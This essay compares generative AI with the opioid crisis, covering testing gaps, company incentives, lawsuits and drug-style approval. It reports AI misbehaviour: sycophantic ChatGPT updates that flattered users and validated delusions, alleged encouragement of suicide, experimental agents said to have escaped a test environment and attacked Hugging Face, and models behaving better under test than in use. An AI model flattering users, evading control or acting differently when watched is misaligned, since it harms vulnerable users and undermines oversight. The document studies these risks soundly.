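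Some faults have appeared only in long conversations. In February 2023, days after opening its Bing chatbot to the public, Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead it to give strange and hostile replies. The company limited conversations to five exchanges. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The chatbot might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI's tests had also failed to stop the overly flattering update it withdrew that spring.

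The trials on users have the same gap. Conversations in Kirk and colleagues' study lasted five to ten minutes, and Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after each conversation. Neither kind of test has covered someone who talks to the same companion for three hours every night.

### What remains out of reach

The trials have measured a few effects fairly well. Soon after people lose access to AI, they can perform worse or better at a task, depending on how they had used the AI. Warm chatbots increase attachment over a month without improving wellbeing, and two weeks without AI makes regular users slightly less lonely. It is still only a suspicion that a year with an AI companion makes people unhappier, that experts who use AI lose skills permanently, or that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

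All of these trial designs would miss some other effects, even with more participants. Each trial compares individuals, so it can't show what happens when a whole school or profession changes at once. If most pupils in a class use AI, the teacher will set different work, which also changes the education of pupils who don't use it. None of the trials follows children into adulthood or measures effects on the families and colleagues of heavy users.

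People who have never used chatbots are also getting harder to find, as happened with opioids. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to a 2026 survey that JCOTS cites, and Zhao and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly have to study people who stop using them.

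## Whether AI companies face the incentives opioid makers faced

Purdue earned more when doctors prescribed OxyContin to more patients, at higher doses or for longer, so it profited from the kind of use that nobody had tested. AI companies face several of the same pressures.

| Force | Opioid makers | AI companies | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that grows with use | Every extra pill brought in money | Business customers pay by volume, but most individuals pay a flat fee or nothing | Partial |
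| Competition | Several companies promoted extended-release opioids | Companies release new models every few months | Documented |
| Free or cheap first access | Coupons for free OxyContin | Free versions for anyone | Documented |
| Claims of safety | Purdue admitted misleading marketing | Several states allege misleading claims | Partial |
| Company-funded research and teaching | Purdue paid for courses and speakers | Companies study their own products and help pay for teacher training | Partial |
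| Surrogate measures | Pain scores after a few weeks | Benchmark scores and users' ratings | Documented |
| Proven concealment | Guilty pleas in 2007 and 2020 | None so far | Absent |

### Revenue, competition and free access

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. Someone who uses it for five hours a day costs OpenAI more than someone who uses it for five minutes, but doesn't necessarily bring in more money. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it so much. A business whose only revenue came from subscriptions would, like a gym, do best with customers who pay for years but rarely use the service.

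Heavy use can still earn AI companies money in other ways. Businesses that build products on AI models usually pay by the amount of text the model processes. OpenAI also began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, which makes users' time more valuable to it, though the company said it would not optimise for time spent.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations to gather training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks believing he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks he would need the paid version to develop the theory, and he bought it immediately. The conversation is disturbing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way.

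There is better evidence that OpenAI's managers wanted people to use its products more, however they were priced. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had told staff the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Turley said the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Competition may also explain why OpenAI cut some testers' time with new models from months to days.

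Competition can also reward caution. A hospital or bank has good reason to pay for the more reliable model, and Anthropic has marketed its chatbot, Claude, as ad-free. Opioid makers had less to gain from caution, because the doctor who chose the drug didn't suffer the side effects.

AI companies offer free access on a far larger scale than Purdue did with its coupons. In 2025 Google offered students a free year of a paid AI plan, and OpenAI offered one to users in India. But email, maps and search engines also spread through free versions, which let people find out without paying whether a product is useful to them. A free month of ChatGPT is also much less risky than a free month of oxycodone, because people who stop using a chatbot don't go into physical withdrawal.

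### Safety claims, research and test scores

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal crime. It admitted that some employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three more crimes in 2020, for misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to stop suspicious prescribing and for paying kickbacks to doctors and to Practice Fusion, a maker of medical records software.

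The claims at issue in the AI suits are vaguer than Purdue's claim about addiction, which was specific and important to the decision to prescribe. The Florida Attorney General's Office objects to OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", but "safe by default" could mean several things. The office also objects to adverts that show the chatbot helping to run a farm or manage someone's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes, and a court would have to decide whether that notice is enough for someone who has seen adverts recommending ChatGPT for health care.

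AI companies also pay for professional training, as Purdue did. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union, to train teachers to use AI. Teachers need such training, as doctors needed training in pain. The worry is that the companies paying for it also sell AI. Nobody has measured whether the training changes how much AI schools buy.

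Much of the research on users also depends on the companies, because they hold the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history of the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Privacy can be a good reason to refuse, but outsiders then cannot check the company's account.

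AI test scores are the closest parallel to twelve-week pain scores. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Some people left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow good suggestions. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and users may get better questions from newer ones. But the models' high scores when working alone would have been a very poor guide to how much they helped the public.

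Opioid makers had a weaker excuse than AI companies for relying on surrogate measures, since the FDA reviewed their trials and could have demanded longer ones. AI companies use benchmarks mainly to compare models and attract customers, and no regulator has accepted a benchmark score as proof of benefit. But the scores still encourage people to trust a model with their health.

### The flattering update

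GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed what they said, including bad plans and delusions. After complaints, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI then explained that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened another signal that had been holding flattery in check. Its usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

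The New York Times reported that users in the trial were also more likely to come back daily. This is a well-documented case of a company treating quick approval as a sign of benefit when it had commercial reasons to like the result. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI planned to make people dependent, because the company withdrew the update within days and published an embarrassing explanation.

OpenAI could change the model for everyone at once, which is faster than a drug company could have corrected its product. Purdue took years to develop a harder-to-crush tablet, and people still had old tablets at home.

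Withdrawing the update removed an unusually bad form of the flattery, but ChatGPT continued to flatter users. Brooks's long conversation took place in May 2025, after the withdrawal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

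### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built daily routines around the older model, and others described losing a friend or a partner. In response to their protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

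These protests show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not how many were clinically dependent on it. People also complain when a company discontinues a favourite car or changes a word processor. Nobody followed the users who lost GPT-4o to find out whether they became more depressed, moved to another companion or were fine a month later. The studies of rapid opioid reductions did measure harms of that kind and found serious ones.

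The two episodes show how a product can become harder to withdraw once people like it. OpenAI easily withdrew the flattering update, which had been out for days. GPT-4o had been out for more than a year when OpenAI first tried to remove it, and removing it took another six months. OpenAI also restored the model only for subscribers, which gave attached users a reason to pay. Yet it eventually removed the model over those paying customers' objections, so the revenue from them evidently wasn't enough to keep it available.

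### What the companies have disclosed

AI companies have published far more unwelcome evidence than Purdue did. With each major model, they usually release a document describing the model's risks and its failures in tests. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and co-ran the month-long trial in which heavier users were lonelier. In their study at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less when they used AI. In 2026 some companies, including Anthropic, also asked for binding rules on frontier models.

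This is good evidence against simply equating AI companies with Purdue. It doesn't show that they disclose everything important, because each company chooses what to study and publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. Calls for regulation can also serve a company's interests, since large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones. People in the industry also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

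Lawsuits may discourage disclosure. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the month-long research trial as evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonelier. The trial couldn't show that, and the complaint doesn't mention that OpenAI helped run it. A company lawyer who read the complaint might reasonably advise against running another such trial.

### How opioid makers ended up in court

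Individual patients who sued Purdue in the early 2000s mostly lost. They had to prove that OxyContin had caused their addiction, and the company could blame the patient's misuse or the doctor's prescribing. Appeal courts also cut down the groups of patients who tried to sue together, according to Bloomberg Law. Prosecutors meanwhile mostly pursued corrupt doctors and traffickers.

The successful suits came from governments, which had paid for treatment, policing and foster care. Many governments claimed that the companies had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as health. A county making this claim doesn't have to trace each death to one company's pill. States also used consumer-protection laws, which let them seek penalties for misleading marketing without proving that it had harmed a particular patient.

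Public nuisance claims led to settlements more often than to final judgments. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's supreme court overturned the decision in 2021, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. Ohio's supreme court rejected a similar claim against pharmacies in 2024. But with thousands of cases pending, most large defendants preferred to settle. Johnson & Johnson and three distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion in a deal that became final in 2022, and later settlements took the US total above $50 billion. Purdue, Mallinckrodt, Endo, Rite Aid and Insys filed for bankruptcy. In November 2025 a judge approved a $7.4 billion plan for Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, after the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier one.

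The suits also made internal documents public, and researchers now use them to study how the companies promoted opioids. But this took a long time, partly because courts kept evidence secret. Reuters found in 2019 that a West Virginia judge had sealed evidence about Purdue's marketing in the case the state brought in 2001. Purdue settled that case for $10 million in 2004, and doctors elsewhere went on prescribing opioids without seeing the evidence.

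Canada was even slower. In August 2018, British Columbia sued more than 40 opioid companies on behalf of all the country's governments, and it passed a law to make health costs easier to recover. Purdue's Canadian company agreed in 2022 to pay CAN$150 million. Other companies challenged British Columbia's right to represent the other governments, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that right in November 2024. A court allowed the class action to proceed in January 2025, 29 years after OxyContin's approval.

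Legal action over chatbots has started sooner:

| Event | OxyContin (launched 1996) | ChatGPT (launched November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| First suit by a US state | 2001, after 5 years | 2026, after 3½ years |
| First suit by a Canadian government | 2018, after 22 years | 2026, after nearly 4 years |
| First guilty plea | 2007, after 11 years | None |
| First national US settlement | 2022, after 26 years | None |

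### The suits against AI companies

The first suits were private claims over deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Other families have brought claims over suicides, killings and, in one case, a young man's death from a combination of drugs. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a family alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged a man to stage a mass attack and then to kill himself. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A California court is handling many of them together.

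On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint closely follows the pattern of the opioid suits, with claims of deceptive marketing, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and to hold Altman personally liable. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This request goes further than the opioid suits, which mostly sought money and limits on marketing.

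On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Texas has also sued OpenAI, alleging that its product gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

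Two other government suits have less in common with the opioid cases. British Columbia, which led Canada's opioid litigation, sued OpenAI in California in September, accusing it of failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's use of ChatGPT (Blake, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). California's suit of 16 November concerns a July cyberattack by experimental OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped its test environment (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). It makes the same kind of nuisance claim as the opioid suits, but for failing to control AI systems rather than for harming their users.

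OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case, and has argued that Adam broke its terms of use, had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. Opioid makers also blamed misuse, sometimes to divert attention from their own conduct, but the argument can be true in a particular case. In response to the eight states, OpenAI said it has parental controls, break reminders and extra safeguards for teenagers. Levy reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that average is little help in understanding the few who use it for hours.

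AI companies have legal defences too. OpenAI has invoked the constitutional right to free speech in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Companies may also claim protection under Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people post. Courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Families still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Bloomberg Law warns companies against complacency, because opioid makers had little success with defences they had thought strong, such as the claim that federal law overrode state suits.

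The states' evidence is thinner than what governments eventually had against opioid makers. Governments suing those companies could cite hundreds of thousands of deaths and, in time, the companies' own files. Florida's complaint relies mostly on news reports, OpenAI's public statements, short studies and other people's lawsuits. Some of the chat logs it quotes are alarming, but they don't show how common such cases are. Character.AI, the companion platform, settled several families' claims in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether its product had caused the harm. By early December 2026 no court had found that an AI company concealed known dangers as Purdue did.

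## The main objections to the comparison, and the replies

Even if AI companies share some of Purdue's incentives, opioid prescribing may be the wrong case to learn from, because people remember it for going badly.

### A case picked for its outcome

Many other technologies reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone could study their long-run effects, and then did little of the harm that people feared. Looking only at disasters can make any fast release seem reckless.

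Mobile phones spread across most of the world while many people worried that they caused brain cancer, and it now seems that they don't. In 2024 a large review for the World Health Organization found no link between phones and cancers of the head, according to ARPANSA (2024), the Australian radiation safety agency whose scientist led the work. Medicine Today's *Mobile phones are not linked to brain cancer* reports that the review included 63 studies and found no link even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. The World Health Organization's cancer agency still listed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" at the time, as The ASCO Post's *Mobile Phones May Not Be Linked to Brain Cancer, WHO-Backed Study Finds* notes. The review also didn't cover the effects of what people do on their phones.

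Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give encryption as another example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals hide their messages. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Industrial chemicals called PFAS are a contrasting case. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that in about 1961 toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont realised that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then the chemicals were in food packaging, water supplies and people's blood.

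The essay uses PFAS as an analogy for AI harms that build up unnoticed, such as software that consistently ranks certain job applicants lower, which is much harder to spot than an outright rejection. PFAS are a better match than opioids for this sort of harm, which falls on people who never chose the product, but a worse match for a chatbot that does most damage to its heaviest users. A company can also replace a faulty model far more easily than anyone can remove PFAS from a river.

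Examples on both sides are easy to find but much harder to count fairly. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments restrict something that turns out to be harmless. Their chapter belongs to a European series of case histories whose first volume covered only harms that governments had failed to prevent. They checked 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine, including the US response to swine flu in 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. They judged about a third to be real risks and another third, including mobile phones, to be unsettled.

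Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of this analysis could classify even nonexistent risks as real, for instance by treating uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. A bigger problem with applying the count to AI is that all 88 cases began with an alarm, so the list could not have included a harmless technology that nobody worried about.

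A fair test would select products based only on what people could see when they went on sale, then count how many did serious harm. It might include every product that millions of people used heavily within a few years, that companies had tested for only weeks, and that earned more as use grew. Nobody seems to have done this, and people would still argue about which products belong on the list.

People already disagree about which technologies AI should be compared with. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual effect on the economy isn't enough to put AI in that group. The choice of comparison matters because each one tends to come with a policy. As the essay on PFAS observes, people who compare AI with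 nuclear weapons mostly want arms control, while people who compare it with electricity want investment and few restraints. Someone who compares AI with opioids will probably want a regulator like the ones for drugs.

The selection objection is right that the opioid record can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause lasting harm. But the record can show how one kind of failure happened, and people can check whether the same steps are occurring with AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the examples of tobacco and oil companies in this limited way. It cites their misrepresentation of data to argue for transparency, and warns that AI companies may not have the same motives.

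### A changing product

OxyContin's active ingredient was the same in 2006 as in 1996, so a ten-year study would have described a drug that was still on sale. AI models rarely last that long. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading companies released major new models, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A drug also has a known mechanism and a few main uses, whereas people use the same chatbot for homework, programming, medical questions and companionship.

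In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) treat changes to AI models and how they are used as a basic obstacle to copying drug regulation. Regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. But an AI developer can retrain its model, and other companies can build it into their own products. Either change may alter the risks.

Research already lags behind the release of new AI models. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. When a study came out, the newest model it tested was typically 281 days old, or 395 days for journal articles. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor, and only three studies had clearly rerun their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so they may not be typical.

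*A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes a lack of evidence about a product from rapid changes to the product that can make even good evidence obsolete. Researchers can eventually fill the gap in evidence if the product is stable. There was little long-term evidence on opioids, but the drugs stayed much the same, while generative AI has both problems.

Replacing a model might at least limit the harm, and ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 offers some evidence of this. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in conversations of 20 turns. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, human graders recorded about three times as much flattery, escalation and other bad behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. The graders agreed only moderately, but the gap is large, and vulnerable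 users were probably safer after the switch. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them.

Updates can also make a product worse. Kirgis and colleagues ran some tests through the developer API and found that the same model endpoint behaved in opposite ways two months apart. A company can make such a change without telling anyone.

Replacing a model therefore limits harm when only one version has the fault and the company notices it and wants to fix it. It does little about effects that all versions share. For example, a pupil who copies answers from a chatbot will probably learn little, whichever model produced them.

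Long studies can stay useful for these shared effects. Iacono suggests that claims about what a model can do go out of date quickly, while findings about trust, learning and work often last longer. Cigarette makers added filters and cut tar while researchers were following smokers, but the studies still established that smoking kills. A comparable study of AI would follow people grouped by what they used it for and how much, and record which models they used. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports of mental-health harm, calls for long-term monitoring that accounts for model updates.

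Conditions in the opioid case were also less stable than this objection implies. The molecule didn't change, but prescribing and the illegal market did, so the FDA's largest long-term study was already out of date when the agency's advisers discussed it.

Rapid change can even make a technology harder to correct. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, the technology is hard to change. A school can replace one chatbot with another in a day, but it would find it much harder to return to homework done without one.

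### What people already knew

Doctors already had evidence before 1990 that opioids are addictive. A summary in the AMA Journal of Ethics describes the recent crisis as the third era of opioid harm in the United States. It links the first to a 1914 drug law and places the second between 1950 and 1970. Part of the failure after 1990 was therefore ignoring existing evidence, so the crisis may offer little guidance on a technology with no such history.

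This is largely right, but doctors hadn't forgotten the old danger. Porter and Jick's letter and the slow-release tablet gave them reasons to think it didn't apply. The mistake was to set aside a known risk for reasons that hadn't been tested.

AI companies know about at least one comparable risk, sycophancy, which researchers have been documenting in language models since at least 2023. Georgetown Law (2025) notes that leading AI firms do not deny that sycophancy can cause serious harm, especially to users with mental-health problems.

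OpenAI said of its flattering April 2025 update that some testers had found the model slightly off. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that managers went ahead because users who tried it came back more often. If that is accurate, OpenAI disregarded a risk its own staff had identified. It withdrew the update within days, though, whereas the FDA took more than five years to remove the claim about slow release from OxyContin's label.

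A company might argue that a newer model has solved the problem, much as slow release was supposed to solve the problem of opioid abuse. The tests of GPT-5 are better evidence than the FDA had for slow release, because they compared the new model directly with the old one. But they measured the chatbot's replies to a simulated user, so they don't show how much harm the change prevented.

Nobody knows how often sycophancy injures people, and doctors in 1996 knew far more about opioid addiction than we know about this harm. Most of the 185 reports involved ChatGPT, and in almost half the chatbot had validated the person's delusions. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones, which might reflect flattery. But these were retrospective accounts from people who had chosen to report harm, and the researchers couldn't verify diagnoses or show that the chatbot was the cause.

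Some effects of AI may have no precedent. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know what to look for, such as liver damage, and have had decades to learn how to measure it. But AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. They compare this with the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The opioid case is a useful warning about known risks that companies play down, but it is much less useful for risks that nobody has foreseen.

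### A drug that regulators had approved

OxyContin had much of what supporters of an "FDA for AI" want. Purdue ran trials before selling it, the FDA reviewed the results, and patients needed a doctor's prescription. A disaster followed anyway, so perhaps the lesson is that approval doesn't work.

Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, blames the agency's mistakes in approving and labelling opioids. In a newspaper opinion piece, Kolodny (2021) adds that Wright, an FDA official involved in OxyContin's approval, later joined Purdue on a salary of $379,000 a year. Kolodny has served as an expert witness in the opioid lawsuits. The job offer doesn't prove that Purdue bought the approval, but it is a good reason to worry about a regulator's independence. Noah (2019), a law professor, thinks the medical establishment deserves more blame than many commentators realise,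 which suggests that requiring a prescription also failed as a safeguard.

Approval may even have made matters worse, because US and Canadian regulators had accepted claims that Purdue could then use to promote OxyContin. Doctors might have been more suspicious of the same claims if no government had backed them. An AI company would presumably be just as keen to advertise that a regulator had found its chatbot safe after a few weeks of tests.

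Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim (2018), in *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation*, raise the narrower problem that it is uncertain how far the FDA may consider the behaviour of doctors and patients when it decides whether to approve an opioid. If reviewers assume that everyone takes the drug as directed, they will miss cases in which a relative takes the patient's pills. A regulator that tested a chatbot only on the uses its maker intended would make a similar mistake.

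The disaster caused by approved opioids doesn't show that opioids with fewer controls would have done less harm, and the best evidence suggests the opposite. The FDA's approval applied in every US state, but NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* reports that over two decades, OxyContin use per person was about 50% lower in the five states that required triplicate prescription forms. Overdose deaths also grew more slowly there. The extra check on use evidently reduced harm that approval alone had not prevented.

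The argument that approval fails also has a selection problem, because disastrous approvals become famous while the harm that refusals prevent usually goes unseen. Thalidomide is a rare exception. The FDA withheld approval in the early 1960s, and the United States avoided most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

The opioid experience weakens the case for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA, but it does not justify releasing AI without review. A regulator that treated benchmark scores as proof of long-term safety would repeat the FDA's error of relying on trials that lasted weeks.

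### Slow harm and sudden harm

Opioid deaths rose over many years, which gave governments time to count them and change course. By contrast, if an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, or an AI agent escaped its operators' control, most of the damage might happen within days. The damage could reach people who had never used AI, and it might be impossible to undo.

For everyday chatbot use, this difference is smaller than it seems. Opioids also killed many people who had no prescription, and gradual harm from chatbots may be harder to count than overdoses. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where research on harm remains inconclusive and contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends while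 talking to an AI companion is much closer to the social media case, because no toxicology test can identify the cause.

The comparison with opioids does fail for sudden harms. Writers who worry about catastrophe more often compare AI with nuclear technology, the obvious precedent for harm on that scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because it relies on a single case.

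Sudden harm from AI would be unlike the harm from opioids, but this difference strengthens the case for caution. When harm builds up slowly, the total depends on how soon people notice and respond. Alpert and colleagues found that OxyContin's launch was still affecting the growth in overdose deaths twenty years later, so a prompt response could have prevented many of those deaths. A prompt response can prevent very little if nearly all the damage comes at once, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand.

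They may even have to be in place before a company releases anything. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will misuse it, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face concerns experimental agents that OpenAI was still testing. And once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies, so in that respect the model is more like PFAS than OxyContin.

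Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about the worst of these scenarios. Catastrophic misalignment is a disaster that an AI causes by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative because it may be zero. They also expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. But a system could behave well in minor tasks and badly when more is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, which they regard as an engineering problem.

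Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting releases would achieve much, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. In their later essay, they favour strengthening society's defences instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material and helping hospitals and schools secure their computers. Those defences are worth having whether or not an attacker uses AI. But they take time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

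The opioid record can't show how likely a sudden AI disaster is, but it suggests that governments shouldn't count on reacting quickly to one. Officials had clear warnings about OxyContin by 2001, but opioid prescribing kept rising for another eleven years.

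## Which parts of drug approval could apply to AI before release

If governments react slowly once a product is in wide use, they have reason to ask for more evidence before it is released. Drug regulators already do this, but the opioid record shows that the results can be very bad when they ask for the wrong evidence.

### Required tests joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further, for example by selling it. Many rules have only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, made developers report certain test results but gave nobody the power to stop a release.

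The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company follows the FDA's rules for trials because the agency can reject a drug over a bad trial. It also runs more trials than it otherwise would, since the FDA's standard is probably higher than its own. And a company with other drugs in development wants to keep the agency's good opinion.

Several conditions help this work for drugs. A drug is a single molecule from a known company. Hospitals, funders and statisticians all take part in trials, so a company can hardly run one in secret. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely, because insurers wouldn't pay for it. Trials enrol enough people for researchers to estimate the risk of a known harm.

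Frontier AI mostly lacks these conditions, and its models also keep changing. A developer can test a model privately and leave bad results unreported. The model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Another company that builds the model into its own product may lack the expertise, or the information from the original developer, to test that product properly. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody supervises AI developers on a similar scale. They think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

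Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect it, and only a few companies can afford it. Drug approval also took decades to develop. From 1906 the US government could remove bad drugs from the market, but it didn't require a safety review before sale until 1938, or proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could learn gradually too, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms might occur before the regulators had finished learning.

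### Models or finished products

Two research groups are more hopeful about borrowing from the FDA, but they disagree about what a regulator should approve.

In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West, Amba Kak and their colleagues favour applying FDA-style checks to finished products, where evaluators can test whether they work as intended. They think the possible harms of an underlying model are too varied to list in advance, and that financial regulation may be a better guide for such models. They take no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

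The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends approval for the underlying models and a second approval for high-risk uses. The institute argues that the models could be as dangerous as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it.

AI Now has the better case for harms like those of opioids. Whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier probably depends on its tone, its memory and how it prompts people to return, all of which a company can change without changing the model. The same model might also run both a companion app and a tax program. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that ability is present wherever the model is used, so a check on the model makes more sense.

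### Proof of safety and benefit

Approval puts the burden of proof on the maker. Purdue had to meet that burden only for a few weeks of treatment, which left patients and the public to bear it for the years of use that followed. If the FDA had applied the rule to long-term use, OxyContin's label would have limited the length of treatment until Purdue produced longer trials. Purdue would then have had a reason to run those trials quickly, unlike the companies that took years to enrol 29 patients while their drugs stayed on sale.

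The maker of an AI companion might similarly have to show that its users don't become lonelier by more than an agreed margin. But nobody has agreed on the margin, how to measure loneliness or who should run the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds much the same problem in OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI, where the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions to do the assessing mostly don't exist yet.

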